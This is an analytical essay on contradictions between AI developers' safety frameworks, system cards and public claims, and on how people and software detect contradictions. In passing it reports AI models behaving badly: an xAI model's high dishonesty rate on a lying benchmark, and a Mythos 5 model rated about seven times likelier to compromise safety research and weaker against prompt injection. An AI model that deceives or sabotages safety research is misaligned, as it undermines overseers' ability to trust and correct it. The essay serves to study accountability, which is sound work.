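In February 2026, version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* dropped the commitment to pause if Anthropic couldn't meet its safety thresholds. The old commitment conflicts with the new policy only if someone leaves out the dates.

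Gallagher quotes two reasons given by Anthropic's staff. Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure.

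Karnofsky's point matters to anyone looking for contradictions because a company can avoid them by persuading itself that a model's rating is low. If the company has a strict rule, wants to release the model and would lose a lot of money by waiting, the rating is the only claim it can still adjust. The danger is greatest when the evidence is unclear. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026) notes that Anthropic has acknowledged that confidently ruling out some thresholds is getting harder and can require subjective judgement. Removing the commitment to pause relieves the pressure on the rating, but it also removes a promise that outsiders could have held the company to.

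The change may contradict an older promise. Gallagher writes that at a summit in Seoul in 2024, the major US developers promised world leaders that they would maintain and adhere to their safety frameworks. Anthropic broke that promise by dropping the pause if "maintain" meant keeping the commitments in those frameworks, but not if it meant having a framework and keeping it up to date. The second reading seems more natural, since developers expected to revise these documents as they learned more, but it makes the promise much weaker.

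The policy's use of the term "AI Safety Level" (ASL) also changed. Samadi reports that earlier versions used ASLs as a scale that linked a model's capabilities to predefined safeguards. In more recent versions, the term refers mainly to groups of safeguards. An older statement that a model is at a certain ASL may therefore describe the model's capabilities, while a newer one may describe Anthropic's safeguards for it.

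### OpenAI's two uses of "severe harm"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers OpenAI's legal duties in California and the European Union, also uses the term "severe harm" but doesn't define it separately. That framework's definition of systemic risk includes "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm" and the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

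If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, the older definition's threshold is at least 40 times higher for deaths and 200 times higher for money.

Suppose the worst a model might do is help someone carry out an attack that would kill 200 people. The statement "This model creates a risk of severe harm" could then be true in a report under the legal framework and false in a report under the *Preparedness Framework*. The two reports would seem to contradict each other to a reader who assumed that "severe harm" means the same in both. This example is invented, and OpenAI does not appear to have published such a pair of statements about a real model.

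Readers can easily be confused because the documents share so much wording. In both, OpenAI writes that it uses a holistic process to evaluate "whether frontier capabilities create a risk of severe harm." In the legal framework, OpenAI helpfully warns that the *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently, but this warning concerns a different term.

The legal framework's middle cybersecurity tier also closely matches the High threshold in the *Preparedness Framework*, and its top tier matches Critical. OpenAI originally chose those thresholds to identify models that could contribute to thousands of deaths. A less capable model might still help cause 60, so the thresholds may be too high for harm on that smaller scale. OpenAI could reply that its safeguards also cover harms below the severe level, as it states in the footnote defining that term, and that the legal framework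 has a lower tier. Neither point shows that the same thresholds are right for both levels of harm.

Definitions of this kind vary between companies and over time. In August 2025 xAI focused on events with more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. By December it had adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers death or serious injury to more than 50 people. OpenAI's $1 billion example resembles the California definition but mentions only deaths, not injuries. The word "including" means that OpenAI's definition doesn't exclude injuries, but a careless reader could think it does.

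### What produced the mismatches

The cases have different causes, so different evidence would settle them:

| Documents compared | Main cause | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| xAI's MASK limit and Grok Code Fast 1 | Scope | A record from before the release showing which models the limit covered |
| xAI's two statements about the Grok 4 Fast system prompt | Probably reused text | The system prompts in use at the time |
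| Google's commitment to evaluate and the Deep Think update | Version | The name of the underlying model and the dates of the evaluations |
| Anthropic's promise to pause and version 3.0 | Date | The policy's version history, which already settles it |
| Anthropic's voluntary and legal policies | Audience | A statement of which promises the law enforces |
| OpenAI's uses of "severe harm" | Definition | A separate definition in the legal framework |

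Only the xAI documents contradict each other on an ordinary reading of the company's own words. Google's would too if its additional evaluations never took place. The mismatches in Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents can mislead readers even though all the statements could be true.

A difference in date or version is usually the easiest explanation to check, because a company either changed a document on a certain day or didn't. Explanations based on scope or definition give the company more leeway, since it can add a qualifier after someone has noticed a problem, so it matters whether the qualifier was public before the conflict arose. xAI's exception for coding models first appeared in the card for the model that needed it. Similarly, OpenAI published its narrower reading of the misalignment rule alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. A company may still be honest when it adds a qualifier late, but that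 qualifier deserves less weight than one it wrote before it had anything to gain.

Most of these cases come from the Midas Project and AI Lab Watch, which look for broken promises, so even accurate findings, such as the xAI figures, can't show how often companies' claims conflict or which company is worst. Critics are also more likely to notice a score above a numerical limit than a conflict spread over six documents, which might never come to light. They can miss even the easy conflicts. Gallagher discusses Grok Code Fast 1 and Grok 4.1 but not Grok 4 Fast, which came out between them, scored 63% in one mode and can't be excused as a coding model.

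## Surveys that read many documents

To learn how common contradictions between safety documents are, somebody would have to read a whole class of documents and apply the same test to each. Several research groups have read AI developers' safety documents in bulk to grade them or criticise their reasoning, but none counted contradictions. Most of their methods would probably have missed a contradiction involving three or more claims.

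### Scores for safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and up to 100% for a complete and detailed commitment. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. OpenAI scored 33%, and the median was 18%.

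The researchers gave fewer points for "we may consider" than for "we will", partly because vague commitments make it hard to tell whether a company kept its word. Vague commitments are also hard to contradict, so a high-scoring framework could be involved in more contradictions than a low-scoring one.

Seven of the twelve companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored 0% for internal audit. G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% for external audit because it promised to have outsiders check every year whether it follows its framework. Anthropic scored 75% because it promised outside reviews about once a year but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". OpenAI scored 50% because it promised outside checks of its security and safeguards, but not of whether it follows its framework. No company promised to let outside evaluators write up their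 findings without interference.

An auditor with inside access could settle questions that outsiders can't, such as whether OpenAI had some other safeguard against misalignment in place for GPT-5.3-Codex. But a reviewer who checks only procedure could confirm that the company wrote every required report and sent it to the right people, yet miss that two of the reports disagree.

The scoring could not have caught xAI's conflict over lying. Stelling and colleagues read only frameworks and left out model cards, partly because the cards vary so much in detail. xAI set its limit in its framework but reported the 71.9% dishonesty rate in a model card. Anthropic had two policies by the end of the study, and the researchers scored the more comprehensive one. This made sense for a ranking, but it ruled out comparing the two.

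One of the study's calculations shows why scoring each criterion separately can miss contradictions between them. The researchers calculated that a company matching the best score achieved on every criterion would score 54% overall. But the best passages come from different policies and may not fit together. Anthropic earned the top score for having an executive risk officer, and its policy had the chief executive and that officer make the "ultimate determination". Naver, a South Korean internet company, shared the top score for board oversight, and its policy gave the final decisions to the board or its risk management committee. A company that copied both passages would match the top score on both criteria, but its policy would assign the final decision to two different groups.

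The study came closest to comparing documents when two companies revised their frameworks partway through. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework named three councils that might review its decisions, and version 3.0 replaced them with an "appropriate governance function". Version 2.0 also described one threshold as a substantial acceleration of AI research, such as a doubling of 2020–2024 rates, while version 3.0 mentions only "historical rates". Neither change is a contradiction, but both make the newer version harder to contradict.

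### Grades for companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) draws on a wider range of evidence. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected model cards, policies, interviews, news reports and survey answers on nine companies up to June 3, 2026. It sorted this material under 37 indicators in six areas, and seven outside experts gave each company a letter grade. Anthropic came first with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

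The way the work is divided makes experts less likely to notice that two of a company's documents conflict, though an expert who read everything about the company could. Published frameworks and safety tests fall into separate areas, and not every expert graded every area. In the area that covers safety tests, experts grade what a company did rather than what it promised. In the example of the rule, the rating and the release, one expert might grade the rule and another the rating, and both could reasonably give an A.

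The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and "must assume official reports are truthful". A contradiction between two official reports would be one of the few ways to discover from the documents alone that this assumption is wrong.

The index does conclude, more broadly, that leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI reassure the public in ways that don't match their companies' commercial conduct or their positions on legislation. This is a judgement about a pattern, so readers would need the individual statements, with dates, to work out whether any contradict one another.

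The index's report contains a small joint contradiction. The institute says in the text that it sent companies a 35-question survey, but the contents page lists four groups of 16, 6, 3 and 9 questions, which add up to 34. If those groups make up the whole survey, the five numbers can't all be right, though any four of them could be. The report also gives OpenAI's overall grade as C in a table and C+ in the text, which a reader could catch by comparing just those two claims. Neither error affects the ranking, but together they show that even a careful organisation can publish both kinds of contradiction.

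Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, measured how much 13 companies disclose about their main models. They used 100 indicators, most of them questions about whether certain information is public, such as "Are risk thresholds disclosed?" IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. This drop may overstate how much more secretive companies became, because the team changed the indicators and made several of them stricter, according to Stanford CRFM's summary of the results, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

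The published averages pass a simple joint check. The top three companies average 78, the middle seven 36 and the bottom three 15. Together these give an overall average of about 40.8, which matches the published 40.69 within rounding error.

A transparency score does not depend on whether a developer's disclosures agree with each other. Suppose a developer publishes a 50% limit on a failure rate, a test result of 72%, and the stages of the model's release. It could earn credit for disclosing its threshold, its risk evaluation and its release process, even though together they show that it broke its own rule. If it deleted the limit, the contradiction would disappear and its score would fall. The index is right to reward publishing the limit here, since that is more useful than deleting it, but an investor would be wrong to read a high score as a sign that the documents are consistent.

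Several of the indicators would make an auditor's work easier. They give credit for a change log, clear version numbering, and the code and prompts that outsiders need to repeat a test. According to Wan and colleagues, companies often published too little detail for outsiders to reproduce their evaluations. A narrower study, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), applies a similar checklist to three model reports from spring 2025. It too checks whether each report contains the right information, not whether the reports agree.

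### From test results to safety claims

Developers' individual numbers can be accurate even when readers draw the wrong conclusion from them. Epoch AI, a research group, ran a difficult science test called GPQA on leading models and found that most of the scores developers had reported were close to its own. This is good evidence about those scores, but each comparison checked a score on its own, and an accurate score can still conflict with a company's rule or its description of a release.

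Other researchers have looked at how developers get from a score to a claim about safety. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) examines reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and concludes that the evidence is usually inadequate. Stein-Perlman's main complaint is that the companies rarely explain why their results imply safety.

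For example, OpenAI reported four tests of its o3 model's biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The model did well enough on the first that OpenAI said the test was "reaching saturation", and it matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI still concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, an ability that would have put them above its High threshold. It didn't explain how it reached this conclusion or what results would have changed it.

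OpenAI's statements about o3 don't contradict each other, because none of them connects the model's test scores to its rating. If the company had also written that any model matching experts on those tests counts as High, the rule, the scores and the rating could not all have been true, though any two of them could. Leaving out the reasoning made the report less informative but easier to keep consistent.

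Stein-Perlman also noticed an omission that only a comparison of several cards would reveal. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic wrote that the model had done so well on a biology test called LAB-Bench that the company would "no longer consider it a valid rule-out evaluation", meaning that it would not use the test to show that a model lacked dangerous abilities. For the Claude 4 models, it reported scores below the test's threshold and didn't mention its earlier doubts. Both statements can be true, but they would conflict with a third claim, that the LAB-Bench result helps to rule out dangerous abilities in Claude 4, unless Anthropic had improved the test in the meantime.

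Some numbers look contradictory only because the testers worked under different conditions. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research, and later about 0.72 after it counted several attempts at each task instead of one. Anthropic reported 0.21 for a Claude model on part of another research test, on which METR had measured 0.51, but cautioned that the scores weren't directly comparable. AI Lab Watch treats these gaps as signs that companies underestimate their models. That may well be right, but an auditor shouldn't count the gaps as contradictions. Stein-Perlman describes the examples of weak testing as cherry-picked, so they can't be used to estimate how often companies test badly.

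Samadi, who read eight release documents from four companies, found a similar qualifier in OpenAI's card for its o1 model. OpenAI had tested a near-final version and warned that the released model might perform differently. A customer's different result would therefore not contradict the card.

Comparing system cards with each other is a better way to find such things. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compared Anthropic's card for the two models with four of its earlier cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It found that some of the strongest results depended on private test methods or settings that outsiders couldn't use, and that other companies' cards had the same problem.

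Simula's most serious finding is that some safety results got worse. In tests by the UK's AI safety institute, which Anthropic included in the card, Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research. The model and its safeguards also became less effective against prompt injection (malicious text that changes what a model has been asked to do) and at handling self-harm risks. Simula's researchers objected that Anthropic reported these results with little prominence under a "reassuring headline".

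Whether the headline contradicts the results depends on how strong its claim is. A model that gets worse on three tests can still be safe enough to release, but it can't be at least as safe as its predecessor in every respect. Simula was judging the presentation, so it didn't need to decide whether the claims were contradictory. Its method could find joint contradictions because the same team read several cards, but the team would first need to write down the exact claims.

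*What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) studied the language of 75 safety documents from three AI companies to learn how the companies use the idea of safety to gain authority. It found that they spread responsibility widely among themselves, users and governments but left it unclear who was accountable. The study doesn't help much with finding contradictions between claims because it was designed to answer a different question, but its collection of documents would be a good place to look for them.

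### A campaign group's list of inconsistencies

ControlAI's *Artificial Guarantees* is the nearest thing to a published list of AI companies' contradictions. ControlAI campaigns for tighter control of AI, so it has a reason to choose striking examples and leave out innocent explanations. Its list has nine entries about Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, though one entry appears twice. Each entry compares a statement by a company or its leader with something the company or leader said or did elsewhere.

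Five of the entries show how much the mismatches vary:

| What they said | What they did or said elsewhere | Most likely kind of mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic will not work to advance state-of-the-art capabilities. | Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet and said it "raises the industry bar for intelligence". | A real conflict, if the promise was still in force |
| If AI goes badly, it could be "lights out for all of us". | Altman said his worst fear was the effect on industry. | A change of mind |
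| OpenAI is a nonprofit so that it can "stay accountable to humanity as a whole". | Altman told shareholders that OpenAI was considering becoming a for-profit company. | A change of plan |
| Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. | Anthropic lobbied for fines only after a catastrophe. | Different speakers: a leader's view and a company's lobbying |
| Governments should set up testing and auditing. | Anthropic lobbied against the testing and auditing that California proposed. | No conflict without a further claim |

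The first entry is the strongest because Anthropic described its own model as better than its competitors' on many tests, which would be hard to explain as anything other than advancing the state of the art. An auditor would still need the exact wording and date of the original promise, because a general preference not to push capabilities forward would conflict with the release much less clearly than a promise never to do so.

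The entry about extinction risk pairs a statement of concern with lobbying by Amodei's company. A chief executive is responsible for what the company does, so it is fair to ask Amodei about the difference. But the statement and the lobbying don't contradict each other, because someone can consider a danger urgent and still think a particular law would be a bad way to deal with it.

The two claims in the entry about audits contradict each other only if California had proposed the kind of testing and auditing Anthropic wanted, a third claim that ControlAI doesn't state. The claims would conflict if Anthropic had previously called for exactly those rules, but not if it wanted a different kind of audit.

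The one-line entries give no dates, and each compares only two things. A conflict that takes three documents to show would be hard to fit into a campaign slogan, so a list like this would probably leave it out even if someone had found it.

### Counts from privacy policies and Wikipedia

Researchers in other fields have counted contradictions directly. Andow and colleagues (2019) built a program, PolicyLint, to find them in the privacy policies of mobile apps. A policy might state that the app does not collect personal information and, several paragraphs later, that it collects email addresses. A program that looks for similar wording would miss this, so PolicyLint uses a hierarchy of terms in which an email address is a kind of personal information. It extracts statements about who collects or shares which data, then looks for pairs that contradict each other.

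PolicyLint examined the privacy policies of 11,430 apps and found contradictions that might mislead users in 14.2% of them. The researchers checked 510 contradictions by hand. Some arose because companies redefined common terms, and others because American and European legal definitions differ. OpenAI's two uses of "severe harm" are a similar case.

Later studies suggest that such figures depend heavily on the software. *Consistency Analysis of Data-Usage Purposes in Mobile Apps* (Bui and colleagues, 2021) also considered why an app uses data, and reported contradictions in 18.14% of the policies of about 23,100 Android apps. On a test set labelled by experts, 95% of the contradictions the program reported were real, but it found only half of those that existed. The best earlier method's figures were 19% and 10%.

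Those error rates mean that for every 100 contradictions the newer program reported, about 95 were real and it missed roughly another 95. For every 100 the earlier method reported, only 19 were real and it missed about 171 others. False alarms raise the published rate and missed contradictions lower it, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

In *PoliGraph*, Cui and colleagues (2023) used software that analyses a privacy policy as a whole instead of sentence by sentence, and found that some contradictions reported in earlier work were false alarms. For example, a policy may promise not to collect data in one sentence and say in another that the promise applies only to children. AI developers' documents also separate claims from the qualifiers that limit their scope, often putting the qualifier in a different document.

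Semnani and colleagues (2025) estimated that at least 3.3% of the facts in English Wikipedia contradict another fact in the encyclopedia. They drew a random sample of facts, used a language model to search for passages that might conflict with them, and had people check the results. The true rate could be higher, because the search may have missed some conflicts. Detecting contradictions without human help was much harder. Given one contradictory fact and one consistent fact, the best automatic system would rate the contradictory one as more suspicious about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

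PolicyLint's 14.2% is a share of policies and Wikipedia's 3.3% is a share of facts, so the larger number doesn't show that privacy policies are less consistent than Wikipedia. If each statement in a 50-statement document had a 3.3% chance of being part of a contradiction, independently of the others, about 81% of such documents would contain at least one contradiction.

The Wikipedia rate may not apply to a system card. At that rate, a card with 300 claims would have about ten that contradict something. But Wikipedia has millions of articles by volunteers who mostly never read each other's work, and each fact has an enormous number of others to conflict with. A card has far fewer, and a small group usually edits it, which should make contradictions rarer. However, a developer has commercial reasons to sound both cautious and fast, which could make them more common. There is no good way to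 tell which of these differences matters more.

The contradiction rates for privacy policies apply to safety disclosures a little better, because privacy policies are also company promises about a technical product. But those rates come from single documents, while safety disclosures are spread over frameworks, cards and reports with different dates. Companies also often copy privacy policies from templates, so one badly written template could put the same contradiction into hundreds of policies. The privacy studies counted contradictions between pairs of statements, so their results can't be used to estimate how often three or more claims conflict only as a group.

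No one appears to have published a rate of contradictions for AI safety documents. Zhu's figure of 64% is for poorly explained changes to frameworks, not contradictions. Researchers have used software to look for contradictions in OpenAI's Model Spec, but that is a single document.

Counting the conflicts would be feasible, since only about a dozen companies have published frameworks and a team could read all of them along with the matching cards. Reporting the number of conflicts per company would make the developers that publish the most look the worst, but reporting conflicts per claim would let a developer lower its rate by adding pages of harmless detail.

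## Experiments on how well readers notice contradictions

Experiments suggest that people miss many contradictions even in very short texts, and that experienced financial auditors can overlook sales figures that don't match the rest of a company's business. A team that counted contradictions by reading safety documents would therefore probably miss some.

### Contradictions in short texts

Otero and Kintsch (1992), in *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text*, gave people short paragraphs containing contradictory statements. Many readers didn't notice the contradictions. When those readers later recalled the text, they often remembered only one of the two statements or neither, or they explained the contradiction away.

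The researchers' explanation draws on a theory that readers first take in all the ideas in a text, then settle on an interpretation by strengthening the ideas that fit together and suppressing the rest. This normally helps readers, for example to choose the right meaning of an ambiguous word. But a reader too attached to an early impression or a prior belief can suppress one side of a contradiction in the same way.

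Johnson-Laird, Legrenzi and Girotto, in *How We Detect Logical Inconsistencies*, mention a real case in which people kept a prior belief despite contrary evidence. After the explosion at Chernobyl, firemen showed the engineers chunks of graphite, a material found inside the reactor, but the engineers still didn't believe that the reactor had been destroyed. The article reduces the case to three claims that conflict only when all three are combined: an intact reactor is safe, a safe reactor has no graphite outside it, and this reactor is intact with graphite outside it.

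Readers can miss contradictions even when told to look for them. In *The illusion of knowing*, Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein asked readers to search for contradictions between adjacent sentences. Some readers missed them and still rated their understanding as high, especially when the contradiction came at the end of a three-paragraph text. A reader's feeling that a document is consistent is therefore weak evidence that it is.

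Readers notice more contradictions when they are asked specific questions. In an experiment in *Text validation*, people judged whether sentences were consistent with what they had read, and they missed almost half of the inconsistencies. When the researchers turned the same sentences into direct questions, people did about as well on the inconsistent items as on the consistent ones. They apparently remembered the information but hadn't used it to judge the sentences. Similarly, someone who doesn't notice that the claim "model M shipped with safeguard S" contradicts an earlier statement might still answer correctly when asked whether M had S.

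In five studies, Khemlani and Johnson-Laird (2012), in *Hidden conflicts*, found that people had more trouble detecting inconsistencies after making up an explanation that resolved one. An auditor should therefore write down a conflict between claims before trying to explain it, for example by assuming that the claims refer to different versions of the model.

### Illusions of consistency

People also make mistakes when the statements are right in front of them, so forgetting could explain only some of these failures. *Illusions in Reasoning About Consistency* (Johnson-Laird, Legrenzi and colleagues, 2000) reported two experiments on this. In the first, 522 of Italy's best school leavers judged whether three sentences about everyday objects could all be true. With "if" sentences, they correctly judged 93% of the consistent sets and 85% of the inconsistent ones. With "or" sentences that had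 an equivalent logical structure, they correctly judged 74% and 73%.

The second experiment used problems designed to mislead. One of them had this form:

- There is a pin or a bolt (or both) on the table, or else a bolt and a nail.
- There is a bolt and a nail on the table.

Almost everyone said that both statements could be true, and only 2% correctly said they could not. "Or else" means that exactly one half of the first statement is true. If there is a bolt and a nail, the second half is true, but the bolt also makes the first half true, so the first statement is false.

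The researchers predicted this mistake from their theory of mental models, which holds that people judge consistency by imagining a situation in which every statement is true. For the first statement, people imagine a pin, a bolt, both, or a bolt with a nail. The last matches the second statement, so they answer yes. They leave out what has to be false in each situation. The first statement allows a bolt with a nail only if "a pin or a bolt" is false, but then there would be no bolt.

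When the second statement was "there is a pin and a bolt", the same shortcut led to the right answer, which 99% of people gave. Across all the problems, people were right 9% of the time when the theory predicted a false impression of consistency and 96% of the time on the matching control problems.

In a later experiment, which Johnson-Laird, Legrenzi and Girotto describe, an instruction that only one of the statements was true replaced "or else", and people made the same kinds of mistake. This counts against the objection that people simply read "or else" as allowing both halves to be true, which would make "yes" correct. In *Illusions of consistency in quantified assertions*, Kunze, Khemlani and colleagues (2010) tested 28 adults on sentences with "all" and "some". The adults were right on 29% of the misleading problems and 80% of the controls. Kunze and colleagues argue that the looser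 reading of "or else" can't explain their results. Their argument works for pairs that people called inconsistent although they were consistent on either reading, but not for pairs that people wrongly called consistent, because the looser reading can make an inconsistent pair consistent.

People can also see a contradiction where there is none, which matters to anyone who accuses a company of contradicting itself. In another experiment, people judged whether three statements about an object, such as whether a chair was elegant, could all be true. They answered correctly 97% of the time when the first situation they were likely to imagine fitted all the statements, but only 39% of the time when they had to think of another. An auditor can make the same mistake by imagining one way the documents might conflict and not looking for a way they could all be true.

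Developers rarely write sentences like the one about the pin and the bolt, so the 2% figure is weak evidence of how people read a system card. The habit behind the mistake is more relevant, because finding a contradiction depends on noticing what a claim rules out. Instructions can weaken this habit. Goldvarg and Johnson-Laird found in *Illusions in modal reasoning* that people made fewer such errors when told to check their conclusions against the condition that only one premise was true.

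### Auditors who compare words with figures

Financial auditors are paid to notice when parts of a company's reporting don't match. In *Auditors' Reactions to Inconsistencies between Financial and Nonfinancial Measures*, Brazel, Jones and Prawitt (2014) asked auditors to estimate what a client's sales should have been. The researchers had planted a mismatch between the reported sales and nonfinancial measures, a category that includes headcount and production space. The auditors generally missed it, and only a minority used the nonfinancial measures at all.

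In a second experiment, prompting auditors to consider those measures made them more likely to react to the mismatch, especially when the risk of fraud was high. High risk gave auditors a general reason to be suspicious, but it was not enough without the prompt.

The inconsistencies the auditors missed can be a sign of fraud. *Do Auditors and Audit Committees Lower Fraud Risk by Constraining Inconsistencies* (Brazel and Schmidt, 2019) cites earlier research which found that companies committing fraud often report revenue growing much faster than their number of stores or employees. In *Pay attention to nonfinancial measures when performing audits* (Meyer, 2015), Brazel says that companies that inflate their revenues "don't cover their tracks" in the nonfinancial figures.

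Hobson, Mayew and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Experienced Auditors’ Detection of Deception in CEO Narratives*, tested a task closer to reading a risk report. Thirty-one auditors, with an average of 24 years' experience, received the basic financial statements of four real companies and several minutes of each chief executive's answers to analysts. They then judged whether fraud was likely at each company, knowing that about half of the companies were fraudulent. Some auditors also learned that people who lie often feel uncomfortable and that signs of this discomfort can reveal deception.

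| | Fraudulent companies judged correctly | Honest companies judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Without the hint | 43% | 83% |
| With the hint | 70% | 72% |

The hint clearly helped the auditors catch fraud. It may also have made them more likely to suspect honest companies, though the fall in their accuracy on those companies, from 83% to 72%, was not statistically significant. By these figures, auditors in both groups were about 2.5 times as likely to suspect a fraudulent company as an honest one, so an accusation was no more reliable with the hint than without it. Auditors did even worse at finding the relevant passages, flagging only 27% of the sentences that concerned the subject of the fraud.

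The auditors were judging whether an executive was lying, and nobody had planted a contradiction. The study is therefore better evidence of how experts react to suspicious material than of how often they notice contradictions.

Auditors may not pursue a mismatch even when it is pointed out to them. Li, Brazel and colleagues showed auditors the output of a test in which one section of a company's sales data didn't fit the rest (*Inheriting Versus Developing Data Analytic Tests and Auditors' Professional Skepticism*). NC State's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Some Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* gives the results for the 173 participants. Of those told they had developed the test themselves, 54% wanted more work done and took the matter to their boss or the company's management. Only 26% did so when told someone else had developed it, or 34% when they also got a memo explaining how it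 was developed. The researchers attribute the difference to a weaker sense of ownership.

In an experiment by Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues (2020), practising auditors responded to red flags with less scepticism when the tool raising them was often wrong. A list made up mostly of spurious contradictions could likewise make a regulator less responsive to the real ones.

### What a contradiction says about the rest of a source

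Once a reader has found a contradiction, it is tempting to distrust everything else from the same source. In surveys of lay people, police officers, lawyers and judges, people thought that contradicting an earlier statement was the clearest sign of a witness's bad memory, according to Fisher, Vrij and Leins, in *Does testimonial inconsistency indicate memory inaccuracy and deception?*

The experiments they review mostly don't support this. The witnesses, usually college students, watched a filmed crime or a staged event. Researchers interviewed them within half an hour and again up to two weeks later, then compared their answers with what had happened. In one of these studies, answers that stayed the same were 95% accurate, while contradictory answers were 49% accurate. Contradictory answers could be at most 50% accurate, because at least one of each pair must be wrong.

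Witnesses who often contradicted themselves were almost as accurate overall as witnesses who rarely did. The correlation between a witness's inconsistency and inaccuracy was generally between 0 and 0.35, so one accounted for at most about 12% of the variation in the other. A study of a bank robbery helps explain why. How well witnesses remembered the robber's appearance barely predicted how well they remembered the robber's actions, the bystanders or the objects at the scene.

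Details that witnesses mentioned only in the second interview were also more accurate than many people assume, at 87%. Those they mentioned only in the first were 93% accurate. Adding a detail later is therefore much weaker evidence of error than contradicting an earlier statement.

*The inconsistent suspect*, by Vredeveldt, van Koppen and Granhag, discusses a psychological theory that predicts liars will be more consistent than honest people, contrary to what many people believe. According to the theory, liars rehearse a story and repeat it, while honest people reconstruct the event from memory each time and change some details.

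*What does consistency reveal about credibility?* combines the results of 52 studies with about 4,370 participants. Its measure, g, is the average difference in consistency between truth-tellers and liars, divided by how much individuals vary. The last column of the table converts each average into the chance that a randomly chosen truth-teller is more consistent than a randomly chosen liar, assuming both groups follow bell curves of equal width.

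| What the researchers compared | g | Chance that the truth-teller is more consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Details within one statement | 0.22 | 56% |
| Two statements by the same person | 0.05 | 51% |
| Statements by different members of a group | 0.39 (not significant) | 61% |
| A statement and outside evidence | 1.38 | 84% |

Comparing two statements by the same person was almost useless for detecting lies, but comparing a statement with outside evidence worked well. It worked best when interviewers revealed the evidence late or gradually, because liars who don't know what evidence the interviewers have can't fit their story to it. Vredeveldt and colleagues describe an experiment in which police recruits trained to hold evidence back judged 85% of suspects correctly, compared with 56% for untrained recruits.

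A company's documents are more like a rehearsed story than a memory, because staff can compare them and copy passages between them before publication. The company has less control over incident records and outside tests. An auditor who has such evidence could ask the company to state its position first, and then reveal the evidence.

The finding about witnesses' other answers applies less well to AI safety disclosures. A witness can misremember a robber's face and still correctly remember what a bystander did, but two figures in a system card may come from the same test run. If a contradiction shows that the run was faulty, every figure from that run becomes doubtful. The contradiction gives much less reason to doubt a result that another team obtained with different software.

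### From short texts to a 200-page system card

Glenberg and colleagues put the contradictory sentences side by side. Contradictions are harder to notice in a system card, which can separate the sentences by a hundred pages or leave one of them in another document. Most of the reading experiments also used contradictions between two statements. A reader who has to combine three claims must notice that they are connected before starting the kind of reasoning studied in Johnson-Laird's experiments.

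Expert readers also have advantages that the participants lacked. They can search the text, take notes, return to a passage and ask colleagues. Some badly want to find a contradiction, and the Midas Project published its accusation about GPT-5.3-Codex within days.

The auditor experiments partly address the complaint that psychologists test only students. Professionals also missed mismatches, though the tasks took a couple of hours or less and they had no real client to lose. Auditors on real jobs have more time, but Hobson and colleagues point out that they also have budgets to meet and clients who pay them, which can discourage them from pursuing a suspicion. An unpaid critic has the opposite incentive and may be too ready to see a contradiction.

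Readers who start with the same summary and the same opinion of the company will tend to miss the same contradictions, so adding readers would help less than if they made mistakes independently. Three independent readers who each missed half of the contradictions would together miss only one in eight. Giving each reader different questions to answer from the text would probably work better than asking all three whether the card seems consistent.

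The most direct test would be to plant known contradictions in a real system card, some between two claims and some among three or more, and count how many of them experts find within a week. No one appears to have done this. Without such a test, there is no reliable way to estimate how often a careful reader who reports "no contradictions found" has missed one.

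## Experiments on software that looks for contradictions

Researchers have planted contradictions in several kinds of text, though not in system cards, to see how many of them software can find. Most of the programs rely on a language model, which can compare thousands of sentences for a few dollars. A model given a whole document and a general request to find contradictions usually reports many that aren't real. Narrower questions produce far fewer false alarms, but the programs still miss real conflicts.

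### A search for minimal conflicts

QXR, the repair software that He and colleagues built, uses a language model as a judge. The judge reads a group of claims and answers only "consistent" or "inconsistent". If the answer is "inconsistent", a search method from 2004 called QuickXplain picks further groups for the judge to read until it has isolated a minimal conflict. QXR then removes at least one claim from every conflict it has found, trying to remove as few as possible. It repeats this process until the judge calls the remaining claims consistent.

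Suppose QXR receives these six claims, which include the rule, the rating and the release:

1. Every model with a High risk rating ships with safeguard S.
2. An outside evaluator tested model M.
3. Model M has a High risk rating.
4. Model M costs less to run than its predecessor.
5. Model M shipped without safeguard S.
6. Model M came out in March.

If the judge makes no mistakes, the search goes like this:

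| Claims the judge reads | Answer | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | Inconsistent | There is a conflict somewhere. |
| 4, 5, 6 | Consistent | The conflict needs at least one of claims 1 to 3. |
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | Consistent | It needs claim 1. |
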